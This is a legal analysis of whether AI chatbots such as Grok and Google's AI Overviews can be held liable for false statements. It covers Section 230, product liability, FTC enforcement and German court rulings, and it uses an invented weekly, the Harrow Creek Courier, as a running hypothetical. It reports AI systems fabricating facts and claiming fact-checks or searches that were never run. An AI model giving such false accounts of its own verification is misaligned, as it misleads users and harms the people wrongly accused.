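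The Courier would have the same kind of proof on a much smaller scale, with one lost advertiser and perhaps a few thousand dollars, which would not pay for the expert it needs on negligence. MSNBC has money for experts but no known loss. Neither organisation could use the argument that saved Starbuck's claim for damages. Google said that Tennessee law, which does not presume damages, applied to him, and Judge Adams found that his fear of being attacked because of the false answers would be enough even under that law. A company can't feel that fear, but a photographer could, as could the Bondi survivor whom Grok's reply helped to portray as an actor.

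### Ashley MacIsaac's cancelled concert

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation confronted Ashley MacIsaac with an AI Overview that called him a sex offender, then cancelled his concert. CKOM reports that the First Nation later apologised to him publicly. According to the claim he filed with the Ontario Superior Court in February 2026, the summary said he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. He asked for at least $1.5 million. Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation* noted at the time that no court had tested his allegations.

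No court will now rule in MacIsaac's case. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that a notice of discontinuance ended the suit on 29 July, five days after the ruling in Starbuck's case. Claimants may withdraw because they have settled, run out of money or changed their minds, so the notice doesn't show whether Google had a good defence.

The suit is still useful as an example because MacIsaac had far less to prove than a performer of his standing would in the United States. Canada's Supreme Court rejected the actual malice rule in *Hill v. Church of Scientology* (1995). In *Grant v. Torstar* (2009) it confirmed that a claimant has to show only that the words were defamatory, were about the claimant and reached somebody else. The law then presumes that the words were false and did harm. The claimant doesn't have to show even carelessness,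 so it makes no difference that nobody at Google read the summary first.

The defendant has to prove any defence. *Grant* created a defence of responsible communication for publishers who tried diligently to verify a story of public interest. It fits an AI fact-check badly, particularly one that reports a search that was never run. An Ontario statute also lets a judge dismiss a suit at an early stage if it concerns speech on a matter of public interest. To survive, the claimant must show that the case has substantial merit, that there are grounds to think the defendant has no valid defence, and that the harm is serious enough to outweigh the value of the speech. MacIsaac could point to a lost concert and an accusation of child abuse. An outlet complaining about a misdated clip that 20 people saw could well lose at that stage, even though the rules on fault are strict.

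MacIsaac also argued that Google was liable for "foreseeable republication" of the summary, according to the Irish Examiner's *Canadian fiddler sues Google*. That argument would help the Courier a good deal, since most of the harm to it came from the reader who pasted the chatbot's reply into a group of 4,000 people. The Courier could argue that a company that posts public verdicts on the news expects people to share them.

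A Canadian newspaper or photographer would therefore do better to sue at home than in Delaware or Minnesota, at least if Canadian readers saw the AI's verdict. Collecting the money could be harder. Under the SPEECH Act of 2010, American courts will not enforce a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as much as American law does or the claimant would also have won under American law. A Canadian winner would have to collect from the company's assets in Canada. Google has offices and a large advertising business there, but a claimant against X or xAI would first have to find out what those companies have in Canada.

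## Grok inside X and the dispute over publisher, tool and Section 230

Grok's verdicts appear on X among users' posts, whereas ChatGPT's answers and Google's AI Overviews appear on their companies' own pages. Since 1996, an American law, Section 230, has protected websites from liability for what their users post. If that protection covers Grok, the Harrow Creek Courier, the invented weekly whose flood video a chatbot dated to 2019, would lose in the United States without a court considering whether the reply was false or careless. No court has ruled on whether Section 230 covers Grok. The nearest rulings suggest that X and its sister company xAI would probably fail with this defense if Grok composed the false statement, but would have a much stronger case if Grok quoted it from a user.

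### The 26 words and the definition behind them

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) bars treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker" of information that "another information content provider" supplied. It defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. A company that made only part of the disputed statement can therefore lose this protection.

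Judge Richardson (2022), in *Tyrone Henderson, Sr. v. The Source for Public Data, L.P.*, split Section 230(c)(1) into three requirements that the defendant must establish. The defendant must provide or use an interactive computer service, the claim must treat it as a publisher or speaker, and the information must come from someone else. X meets the first requirement. A defamation suit always meets the second, because it seeks to hold the defendant liable for passing on information with improper content. The dispute over Grok is about the third, whether the information comes from someone else.

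If a company fails the third requirement, the claimant still has to win on the ordinary questions of falsity, fault and harm to hold it liable. Mark Walters lost on those questions in his suit over ChatGPT's embezzlement story.

### Roommates.com, Dyroff and Henderson

Roommates.com, a site that matched people renting out rooms with people looking for them, required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them. Fair housing groups sued over the resulting profiles. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 did not protect the site for those profiles, because the required questions had materially contributed to their alleged illegality. The court did protect the site for an open box headed "Additional Comments", where users could write anything. A site can therefore be a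 host for some of the text on a page and a content provider for the rest.

As an example, the judges said that Section 230 does not protect a website that creates a libel by cutting the word "not" from a user's message denying that somebody stole a work of art. Similarly, a chatbot might read an accurate 2019 article about a flood in another town and announce that the Courier's video dates from 2019. The chatbot, not the article, would have created the falsehood by applying the article to the wrong video.

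X would rather rely on *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group* (2019). A man died from heroin he bought from a dealer he had found through an anonymous discussion site. The site had recommended groups to him and emailed him about a reply. The Ninth Circuit protected the site because its recommendations and notices were neutral tools for passing on what users had written. A bot that answers "is this real?" with links to three local news stories looks much like those tools. In *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (2026), Villanueva accepts that X could make this argument when Grok restates a question or brings up other people's reporting, but thinks it weakens once the model writes the verdict itself. That seems right, since the site in *Dyroff* had written nothing about heroin.

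The conduct in *Henderson*, a case from the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and neighbouring states, comes closer to what a language model does. Public Data collected court, voting and driving records and sold access to them, allegedly providing 50 million searches and reports a year. In criminal records, it replaced the details of the charges with its own summaries. A man named McBride said an employer had turned him down for a job after using the company's misleading and incomplete report on him. The website disclaimed responsibility for errors, and the company did not respond to requests for correction.

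The trial judge had thrown out the case against Public Data under Section 230. The appeals court revived it, partly because the plaintiffs had alleged enough to suggest that Public Data had itself provided the faulty information. Consumer Finance Monitor (2022) distinguishes a host such as Facebook or Twitter from a company that is itself the information content provider. The court let the case proceed even though all of Public Data's raw material came from public authorities and other businesses, just as the raw material of a Grok reply comes from posts and web pages.

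The case is a limited precedent for Grok because the claims arose under a credit reporting statute and the court had to accept the plaintiffs' account as true. Goldman, the law professor who defended Facebook's need to explain its fact-checks, called the opinion "terrible" in *Fourth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Zeran and Section 230* (2022) and said it did extensive damage to Section 230. But much of that damage seems to concern what it means to treat a company as a publisher, a point that a defamation claimant doesn't need to win.

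The decision with the most similar set-up may be a September 2025 ruling by a federal judge in California against Viator, a tour booking site. A woman injured by a falling branch had sued Viator, where she had found the tour, and Viator argued that the tour operator had supplied the listing. The judge noted that Viator had added a "Badge of Excellence", which reflected its own assessment of the tour. *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's contrast with Yelp's star ratings, which only average customers' opinions. For the purposes of that motion, the badge was enough to make Viator a possible creator of the listing. Grok's verdict under the Courier's video is, like the badge, the platform's own assessment of someone else's post. A Community Note is closer to Yelp's star ratings because it depends on users' ratings.

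### Adverts that Meta's AI helped to write

According to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in northern California decided motions in two suits against Meta on 24 March 2026 and reached opposite results. Both suits arose from fraudulent adverts on Facebook and Instagram that had drawn investors into Chinese penny stocks. One ruling addressed whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, and the other concerned the algorithms that spread adverts.

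In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Facebook's algorithms had shown scam adverts to more people. Section 230 barred that claim because the scammers alone had written the adverts. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates further text and images from an advertiser's message. The judge accepted that the tool would not have produced the false promises without "the inspiration from the scammers", but held that, if the allegations were true, the language was "still the creation of Meta".

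If X shows thousands of people a user's post accusing the Courier of fakery, it is in the same position as Meta in *Suddeth*. If Grok writes the accusation, X is in the same position as Meta in *Bouck*, or a worse one, because the advertisers in *Bouck* told the tool what lie to sell, while a reader who asks Grok whether a flood video is real has not supplied a lie.

Winning this point did not save the plaintiffs' case. In June, Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* because a federal securities statute bars suits of that kind under state law, and a second judge dismissed two similar cases on the same ground in July. Goldman calls this a "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a plaintiff past Section 230 ruins the rest of the case. Defamation claimants face a milder version of this problem. After arguing that the words are the company's own, the Courier must show that the company was at fault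 even though nobody there read them.

Meta argued before Judge Seeborg that software, not a human, had reviewed the adverts. He called this argument "confounding", since Meta had chosen to give the job to software and could not use that choice to claim ignorance. If other judges adopt this reasoning, AI companies will find it harder to say that nobody there knew anything. Goldman fairly objects that the judge dealt superficially with the question of when a machine can be said to know something. The judge also thought the adverts looked fraudulent at a glance, whereas nobody can tell at a glance whether a hospital flooded last night or in 2019.

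### The argument that the bot only rearranges

The best textual argument for protecting chatbots comes from Section 230's rarely quoted definition of an "access software provider", whose software may "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", or search, reorganize and translate it. "Digest" is a reasonable description of what an AI Overview does. Congress evidently expected the services it protected to process other people's material as well as store it.

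The 2016 case *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* also supports immunity. Google's search results had joined fragments of two neighbouring court listings, which made a man seem connected to a case of indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit protected Google because automatically trimming a page into a preview had not materially contributed to the alleged harm. Defenders of immunity can argue that a language model does the same on a larger scale, since its sentences derive from text that others wrote, the user chooses the subject, and the company has no opinion about any particular flood. They can add that a company that could be sued over every answer would make its bot refuse to discuss named people and live news, even when it would have been right.

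That practical worry is serious, but the legal argument is much weaker. The definition of an access software provider only determines who counts as an interactive computer service, a requirement nobody disputes. It doesn't say that software that digests content cannot also create content. Every word of Google's misleading preview was on the page it came from, while an answer that dates the Courier's video to 2019 may match nothing anyone ever wrote. Daily Journal makes this point against the "remix" defence, arguing that it should fail when the false information did not exist in any form before the chatbot published it. It also cites Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have met before, and nobody thinks that excuses them from libel.

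Chris Cox, the former Republican congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it does not cover the makers of AI chatbots, according to Reason, though the magazine calls the question hotly debated. A legislator's later opinion about a law is weak evidence of its meaning, but Cox's view makes it harder to argue that Congress meant to cover these companies. Discussing the Starbuck suit in July 2026, Volokh and Bambauer said that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

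AI companies have been slow to rely on Section 230. Character.AI did not raise it when sued over a teenager's suicide, and one commentator told Fortune (2025) that this amounted to recognising that the defence would probably fail. Another possible reason is that a company seeking constitutional protection for its chatbot's words as speech will be reluctant to argue that those words belong to somebody else.

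X might also invoke Section 230(c)(2), which protects good-faith decisions to restrict access to objectionable material, by describing a fact-check as a form of moderation. Daily Journal argues that the provision assumes a platform is moderating someone else's content, so it would not cover what the platform's own system writes. Grok's reply also did not restrict access to the Courier's video, which stayed up.

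xAI has meanwhile started to argue that users are responsible for what they get Grok to make. In July 2026 it sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had used Grok to generate child sexual abuse material. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, this was the first such case, and xAI was facing suits that argued the opposite. Someone who asks for an illegal picture does bear responsibility for it. The reasoning hardly reaches a reader who asks whether a video is real and wants a true answer. It has slightly more force against a user who asks "why does the Courier fake its videos?" and gets a reply that goes along with the premise.

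### When the bot repeats a user's false note

Cases are hardest for both sides when someone other than Grok made the mistake first, as seems to have happened with the Boston footage. For example, a contributor to X's Community Notes might draft a note saying that the Courier's video dates from 2019, and Grok might then repeat the claim.

If Grok replies that "a proposed note on this post says the video is from 2019" and quotes the note, X has a good claim to Section 230 protection. The information came from the note's contributor, and choosing to show other people's words is what publishers do. Goldman thinks *Bouck* may limit Section 230 to cases like this, where a model repeats existing material verbatim, and exclude anything newly written.

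If Grok tells the reader that the video is from 2019, Section 230 protection depends on which test the court applies. If the test is whether Grok wrote new words, X would lose protection. Under the *Roommates.com* test, which is whether the service materially contributed to what makes the statement unlawful, X could argue that the only contribution that mattered was the false date, which the contributor supplied. The *Roommates.com* test fits the statute better, because under the first test an AI Overview that faithfully condensed a false newspaper story would lose protection for changing the wording.

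X would still have trouble under that test. A draft note is one contributor's claim, which other contributors may have declined to approve. When Grok gives the date to someone who asked for a check and doesn't name its source, it presents an unapproved claim as the result of an investigation. The Courier could argue that this presentation made people believe the claim, and could point to the Viator badge. A court would more likely than not deny X protection, but neither side could count on the outcome.

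Anything Grok adds is its own content. No contributor supplied the reference to "multiple fact-checks" that Grok invented about Boston, or the claim that the Courier was passing old footage off as new. The principle applies to people too. According to the same roundup on Goldman's blog, a Missouri state senator who reposted a false accusation could not use Section 230 as a defense for the words he had added.

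The note's author may be a bot, since X lets outsiders run AI note writers. Whoever runs the bot would still count as an information content provider, which can be "any person or entity". There would be no other provider only if X or xAI ran the bot.

Proof would matter more than any of these distinctions. The Courier can see Grok's reply but not the posts and notes the model was given, though X and xAI may have records of them. The defendant has to prove that the information came from someone else, so a gap in the records should count against the company. At the start of a case a judge will have only the allegations, which is one reason Section 230 defences to AI output tend to fail at that stage.

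X could also argue that xAI wrote the reply and is therefore "another" provider, which would make X only a host. Corporate law treats affiliated companies as separate persons. Villanueva counters that one business runs the platform, the model and the interface that displays the answer, though he concedes that this does not automatically defeat Section 230. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told GZERO that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, who may then have a claim against whoever designed or trained the model. In *Henderson*, the plaintiffs alleged that several related companies were jointly responsible for one website, and the appeals court accepted that allegation for the purposes of the appeal. The Courier would presumably sue both X and xAI and allege that they were jointly responsible.

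### The chatbot as a product

Some lawyers would avoid the question of who is speaking by treating a chatbot as a defectively designed product. Their main precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with Character.AI chatbots. She sued Character Technologies and Google. Their defenses included the claim that the chatbots' output was constitutionally protected speech.

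In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let Garcia's suit go forward. *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit* (2025), in Claims Journal, quotes her finding that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM" are speech. Garcia's lawyers, in Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), said the ruling addressed the core issue of whether the language model is a defective product. This slightly overstates the ruling, because the judge allowed the product claims only so far as they concerned defects in the app, not the ideas and expression in it. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision.

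The Courier could point to several design faults. The bot dates breaking-news footage without a reverse image search, never answers "I can't tell", and reports checks it did not run. A claim based on these faults might also get past Section 230. In North Carolina's suit against TikTok, a state judge held in August 2025 that complaints about features such as endless scrolling were aimed at the product's design and did not depend on what users posted.

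More surprisingly, a federal court in Rhode Island that month let a man pursue product liability claims against the maker of Tip411, a service for sending anonymous tips to the police. Someone had used it to send false tips about him, and officers had confronted him aggressively. His claims concern the service's design and its lack of warnings and training. Goldman thinks the decision is wrong and asks what warning would have stopped the person who sent the tips. That objection is much weaker for Grok, because Grok writes the accusation itself.

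I still doubt that a product liability claim would help a newspaper much. Product liability law developed to cover physical injury and property damage, and courts are usually unwilling to extend it to lost income alone. The Courier was also not using the chatbot. Most importantly, it is complaining about a false sentence in an answer, not a design feature such as endless scrolling. American courts do not let claimants avoid the constitutional rules on libel by renaming the claim, as Candace Owens found in Delaware. The list of design faults would be more useful in an ordinary defamation suit, as evidence that the company was careless.

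Judge Conway's remark could also cause trouble for claimants. If a chatbot's words are not speech, it is harder to argue that they are a defamatory statement by the company. The companies have the opposite problem, because they want the output to be speech under the First Amendment, but someone else's speech under Section 230 and, as OpenAI suggested in a footnote in the Walters case, not a publication at all under libel law. A judge who sees all three arguments in one brief will probably ask the company how they can be consistent.

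### A duty that begins with a complaint

Under Section 230, a platform is not liable for a user's defamatory post, even after someone complains about it. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user had posted adverts that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number and offered T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran complained to AOL repeatedly, but the Fourth Circuit held that Section 230 barred his suit. The court feared that if a notice created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about.

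If Grok's replies are the company's own, *Zeran* does not protect them, and a complaint counts as evidence of what the company knew. Some scholars, including Volokh, go further and favour requiring an AI company to take reasonable steps to block a specific falsehood once it has received notice of it. This rule is attractive because it excuses the first error, which nobody could have caught, and because it is feasible, since a company can filter answers about one clip much more easily than it can make a model truthful in general.

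The concern behind *Zeran* applies awkwardly here. The Courier would write to say that its video is genuine and that the bot must stop calling it old, but someone who had posted a fake would send the same letter. A company that complied with every letter would stop debunking hoaxes, so the rule would have to require evidence, such as the original file, and allow time to review it. By then, most of the damage from a false verdict on breaking news would already have happened.

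Villanueva proposes acting earlier, by sending viral claims about wars and disasters to a human operator and no longer presenting chatbots as tools for checking authenticity. He admits that human review would be hard to carry out, since the platform must recognise a crisis claim in real time and Grok typically replies in about a minute. Existing libel law also discourages human review. If an employee approves a false reply, what that employee knew counts in deciding whether the company acted with actual malice, so a company worried about this may prefer to have no reviewer. A legislature that wanted human review would probably have to reward it, for instance by treating it as proof of reasonable care.

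### The Federal Trade Commission

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. It does not require defamation, so it is the only American route considered here that would cover the Glasgow fire, where Grok called a genuine photograph AI-generated without accusing anybody. A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

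Section 230 should not block the complaint, because it would concern what the company said about its own tool. An Illinois appeal court reasoned this way in a December 2025 decision involving Care.com. Parents who had hired an allegedly abusive nanny through the site sued over its statements about background checks, and the court held that the duty not to mislead customers did not require the company to moderate anything users wrote.

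The model for a case about fact-checking is the commission's 2025 action against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised 98% accuracy, but according to the commission, independent testing found 53% on general text. Villanueva concludes that a company that suggests its AI can verify content must be able to substantiate the claim. He thinks a company can suggest this through the design of its service, without any explicit promise, by putting the tool next to the disputed post and inviting people to rely on it.

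A similar case against X would be harder than the one against Workado. Elon Musk's advice to check posts with Grok includes no accuracy percentage that testing could disprove, and X could point to its own warnings and to Grok-3's good result in a comparison with professional fact-checkers. Specific evidence would help the commission more, such as replies that describe checks nobody ran. To argue unfairness, the commission would have to explain why misinformed readers have suffered a substantial injury, although it has usually looked for lost money or danger to health.

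Current policy makes any such case less likely. The commission reopened and set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, on the ground that the order "unduly burdens AI innovation". It cited President Trump's executive order and his AI Action Plan. The Workado case dates from the same administration, so the commission seems willing to pursue sellers who misstate how accurate their AI is, but reluctant to hold them responsible for what it produces. A complaint about Grok could take either form, but at the moment only one about misstated accuracy has much chance of success.

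Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, and the Courier would receive no money from an order against X. State attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer protection laws, as North Carolina's did against TikTok. A newspaper can write to its attorney general at almost no cost, and an investigation might produce internal records that the paper could never afford to obtain in court.

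### Courts and Congress in late 2026

The first ruling on Section 230 and Grok may come from a case about images. On 2 January 2026 a South Carolina woman posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini and posted the result publicly, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. She became the lead plaintiff in a class action against xAI in federal court in northern California. Three teenagers from Tennessee filed another California suit over sexual images of minors, which might test the boundaries of Section 230, according to Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*.

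In the bikini case, as in a fact-check, a bot published its own work on the platform in response to a user, and that similarity matters most. The difference is that the user in the bikini case asked for the offending content, while nobody requests a false verdict. If the court refuses X protection there, X could hardly claim it for a false verdict. If the court protects X because the user was to blame, the Courier can point to that difference.

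No court had ruled on that question by the summer. KQED reported that the parties were arguing over whether X's terms of service bound the plaintiffs, one of whom had opened his account in 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to later versions. Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent on this issue. It could matter to any outlet with an X account that sues, because the court may consider the terms before it reaches Section 230.

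Other courts are narrowing Section 230's protection. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes judges as increasingly reluctant to apply it to generative AI, at least when a defendant asks for early dismissal. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held, in litigation against social media companies, that Section 230 is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, so a company that loses the point early will usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, their coverage on Techdirt, argue that the whole value of the law was getting bad cases dismissed as early as possible. A small forum may be unable to pay for a long case. Google or X can, so for them the change mostly raises the price of a settlement.

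Congress has not settled whether Section 230 covers generative AI. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from the law's protection. Senator Ted Cruz, who two years later accused Democrats of passing off the Boston footage, blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it without a recorded vote. The bill is weak evidence that existing law covers AI, though companies could argue that the exclusion would otherwise have been unnecessary. It never passed, and legislators often propose bills to spell out what they think the law already means.

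More recent proposals would change liability without necessarily touching Section 230. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators want to impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the federal government block unsafe models, and that their draft would also override state AI laws. Defamation is state law but not AI law, so whether a defamation claim survives might depend on how broadly the final text defines what it overrides. In October, a House Democrat circulated draft legislation to make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The Courier's lawyer would first check whether "harmed" includes a newspaper that lost an advertiser.

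## Hamburg and Munich treat AI answers as the company's own statements

No American court has decided whether a Grok reply is xAI's own statement, but German courts have begun to rule on AI answers. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court held xAI responsible for a false claim that Grok had posted on X. In May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court held Google responsible for false AI Overviews about two publishers. Both courts treated the answer as the company's own statement and ordered the company to stop making it. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took the opposite view of AI Overviews in a trademark case. None of these cases was about a photograph or a news report, but the Hamburg case comes closest to an AI fact-check because it concerned Grok's public reply to an X user.

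### Grok's reply about Campact

On 6 August 2025 the @grok account replied in German to an X user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included several environmental groups and Campact, a German campaign organisation, and the reply said that a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. It cited parliamentary reports and *Tagesschau*, Germany's main television news programme, but linked to neither. Campact is funded by private donations, as heise online's *LG Hamburg* reports.

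Campact applied for an interim injunction, a fast order meant to prevent lasting damage before a court can examine a dispute in full. The Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) granted it on 23 September without a hearing because the reply was still online. In its published reasons, LG Hamburg (2025), the court found that an average reader would understand from the reply that Campact received public money. xAI had the burden of substantiating that claim. It had the chance to respond but offered nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as untrue.

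It made no difference to the judges that software had written the reply. They saw no reason why X users would discount a statement merely because it came from the Grok account. They expected users to give its answers particular weight, because the bot describes them as based on facts. They held xAI responsible for the statements because it operated the account and had in any case adopted them by presenting them there.

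That argument is stronger for a fact-check than for a list of subsidised charities, because the reader of a fact-check has asked what is true. The Hamburg court didn't mention X's warning that Grok makes mistakes in its reasons, although the warnings on ChatGPT helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's claim in Georgia.

The order has limited value as a precedent. According to heise online, only a judgment in the main proceedings could set one. The court issued the order quickly, after xAI had not addressed whether the claim was true, and the judges did not discuss the Digital Services Act or whether Campact had to complain first. xAI could challenge the order, and the published copy lists its finality as unknown.

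Jurisdiction also limits who can sue in Hamburg. *Campact v. XAI*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that the judges based jurisdiction on a German reply about a German association, written under a German post for German readers, and not just on X being available in Germany. MSNBC could hardly sue there over an English reply about Boston Common, though a German broadcaster could bring the same complaint about a German reply.

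After the order, heise online asked Grok whether taxpayers fund Campact, and Grok correctly answered no. It added that, as xAI's AI, it respects the law and adjusts its answers accordingly. xAI may have made a change, or Grok may have drawn on news coverage available by then.

### Direct and indirect disturbers

German law lets people demand that a "disturber" stop infringing their rights. The rule comes from property law, and courts apply it by analogy to reputation, including that of companies and associations. A direct disturber causes the infringement by its own conduct. An indirect disturber knowingly contributes to someone else's infringement, for instance by supporting or exploiting it, despite having the legal power to prevent it.

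The classification affects when a company has to act. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, decided that a search engine is normally only an indirect disturber for the pages it lists and does not have to check them in advance. It has to act only once someone gives it specific notice of a violation that is obvious at first glance.

That rule would be nearly useless to a German counterpart of the invented Harrow Creek Courier. A developer that received the paper's letter couldn't tell at a glance whether a hospital ward flooded last night or seven years ago. If it were only an indirect disturber, it could reply that the violation wasn't obvious and leave the chatbot's verdict unchanged.

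A search engine becomes a direct disturber when it adopts someone else's content as its own. It does so if a reasonable average user, considering all the circumstances, would think the company had visibly taken responsibility for what the content says. The Federal Court has told judges to be cautious about finding that a company has adopted content in this way.

### Two publishers and the word "scam"

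The claimants in Munich were a publishing house, which sells through the online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines. When a user typed the shop's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"). On 20 January 2026, that search produced an AI Overview that began, in English translation, "Yes, Verlagshaus24 (GeraMont Verlag) is known for dubious business practices" (Munich Regional Court I, 2026). The answer to a second search on 26 January also began with "yes".

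The two overviews connected the publishers with companies they had nothing to do with. They accused the publishers of luring customers into subscription traps, changing names and web addresses to avoid identification, and billing for business listings after phone calls that never took place. They also gave advice, and SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the German rulings, quotes the line "If you receive unjustified demands, do not pay". Both overviews cited a law firm's warning, but it was about another business and did not mention the publishers.

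The publishers' lawyers sent Google a letter on 2 February, also by email. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February the search still produced an overview with similar main points, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included an explicit warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

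After a hearing in April, the Munich court granted most of the injunction on 28 May 2026. Some reports give a later date. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), published by the broadcaster Deutsche Welle on 12 June, says the court ruled that Friday, but that was the day Google announced its appeal.

### Why the overview counted as Google's own

Google argued that it was at most an indirect disturber, because the overview only displayed other people's information in response to a search. The Munich Regional Court I rejected this argument in several steps (LG München I, 2026).

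In paragraph 34, the judges concluded from the form of the answer that Google was making its own statements. A list of results shows links and short extracts, whereas the overview began by confirming what the user had asked, then described the features of the supposed scam and told readers what to do, in words and an order that no linked page used. The judges added that Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and that nobody else could influence its algorithms.

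In paragraph 35, the judges gave the most weight to the fact that some of the statements appeared in no search result. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or said that they kept changing names. In ordinary search results, the warning about another business would probably not have come up as the leading source, since it had nothing to do with the publishers.

The second argument is much stronger. A claim that no source contains must come from the AI system, and only the company that runs the system can answer for it. The first argument would apply to almost any summary, because summarising means choosing words and an order. The court nevertheless relied on it for part of the ruling. Google had pointed to customer reviews that complained about unfulfilled subscriptions, and the judges replied in paragraph 81 that Google had at least adopted those complaints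 by writing statements that the reviews did not contain in those words.

If an appeal court narrows the judgment, it will probably do so here. The question would matter in a case like the Boston footage, where Grok seems to have taken the false year from a draft Community Note. Under the Munich reasoning, Grok's rewording and confident tone could be enough to make the year xAI's own statement. If invention were necessary, xAI could say that the note's author invented it.

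Google relied on the 2018 search engine ruling, but from paragraph 37 onwards the Munich court explained why that ruling did not apply to AI Overviews. The Federal Court had not required search engines to check the pages they find, because no one could use the internet sensibly without search engines and because they have no contact with the pages' authors. The Munich judges said people can find their way through the internet with links alone, so an AI Overview may be convenient but isn't essential. Google can also check its own summary without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on.

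The publishers and Google had also cited a 2013 ruling on autocomplete. The Federal Court held then that Google was in principle responsible for its search suggestions, because its own program produced them, but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation. The Munich judges distinguished a suggested search term from an answer, because "Verlagshaus24 scam" is at most a question, and the overview answered it with yes. The injunction covers only the answers, so Google may keep suggesting the word "scam".

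Companies are likely to defend their fact-checks by arguing that the user asked a leading question. The Munich court's decision did not depend on the query, although it helped the publishers that Google itself had suggested the incriminating word.

### Links, complaints and the hosting exemption

Google's lawyers also argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court accepted in paragraph 43 that users might be able to check, but held that the chance to disprove a statement through further research does not excuse the speaker. German courts had already applied this rule to newspaper front pages, which some people read without the rest of the paper, and to short teasers on websites and apps, provided the text makes a complete statement by itself. The overview made such a statement and did not warn readers that it might be unreliable. The judges added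 that if everyone had to open every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno 2026), a commentary published on the University of Oxford's law blogs, emphasises the lack of a warning. A company could respond by adding a warning to every answer, but the rule about front-page readers suggests that this would help only a little. The argument about links is even weaker for Grok's verdicts, because most of them include no link.

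If Google were liable only for obvious violations, victims of a false answer would have no remedy against anyone, according to paragraph 46. The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the statements. They could not make Google act either, because it takes some checking to establish that two companies are unconnected. The Courier would be in the same position if a chatbot misread an accurate article about a flood in another town.

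The judges did not decide whether Google was liable before anyone complained. In paragraph 45 they wrote that a duty to check that begins only with a complaint might be worth considering, but they did not need to settle this because it was undisputed that the publishers had complained by email and through the form. They ruled that after a complaint the company must look into more than obvious violations, and found that Google had not compared its text with its sources even after the complaints.

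For false verdicts on breaking news, that open question may be the most important one in the judgment. A direct disturber is ordinarily liable for its statement from the moment of publication. If a higher court adopts the idea in paragraph 45, an outlet would first have to write to the company and wait, and the verdict would do most of its damage in the meantime. The Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop without requiring a prior complaint.

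The judges also held, in paragraph 47, that Google could not rely on the hosting exemption in Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, the EU rule that protects services storing users' content. Google was doing more than hosting, because no user had supplied the overview's sentence about scams.

The court also pointed out in paragraph 28 that Article 6 itself lets national courts order a service to end or prevent an infringement, so the exemption does not rule out injunctions even for genuine hosts. The exemption mainly protects a host from paying for harm it didn't know about. xAI could not easily claim it for Grok's replies. X has a better argument, because it can say that it merely stores another company's reply, and it could argue the same under Section 230.

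### An order to stop, without proof of fault

Neither Campact nor the publishers had to prove carelessness, because a court can order a disturber to stop regardless of fault (Munich judgment, paragraph 31). The arguments about knowledge and care that decided much of Walters's case therefore do little to prevent such an order.

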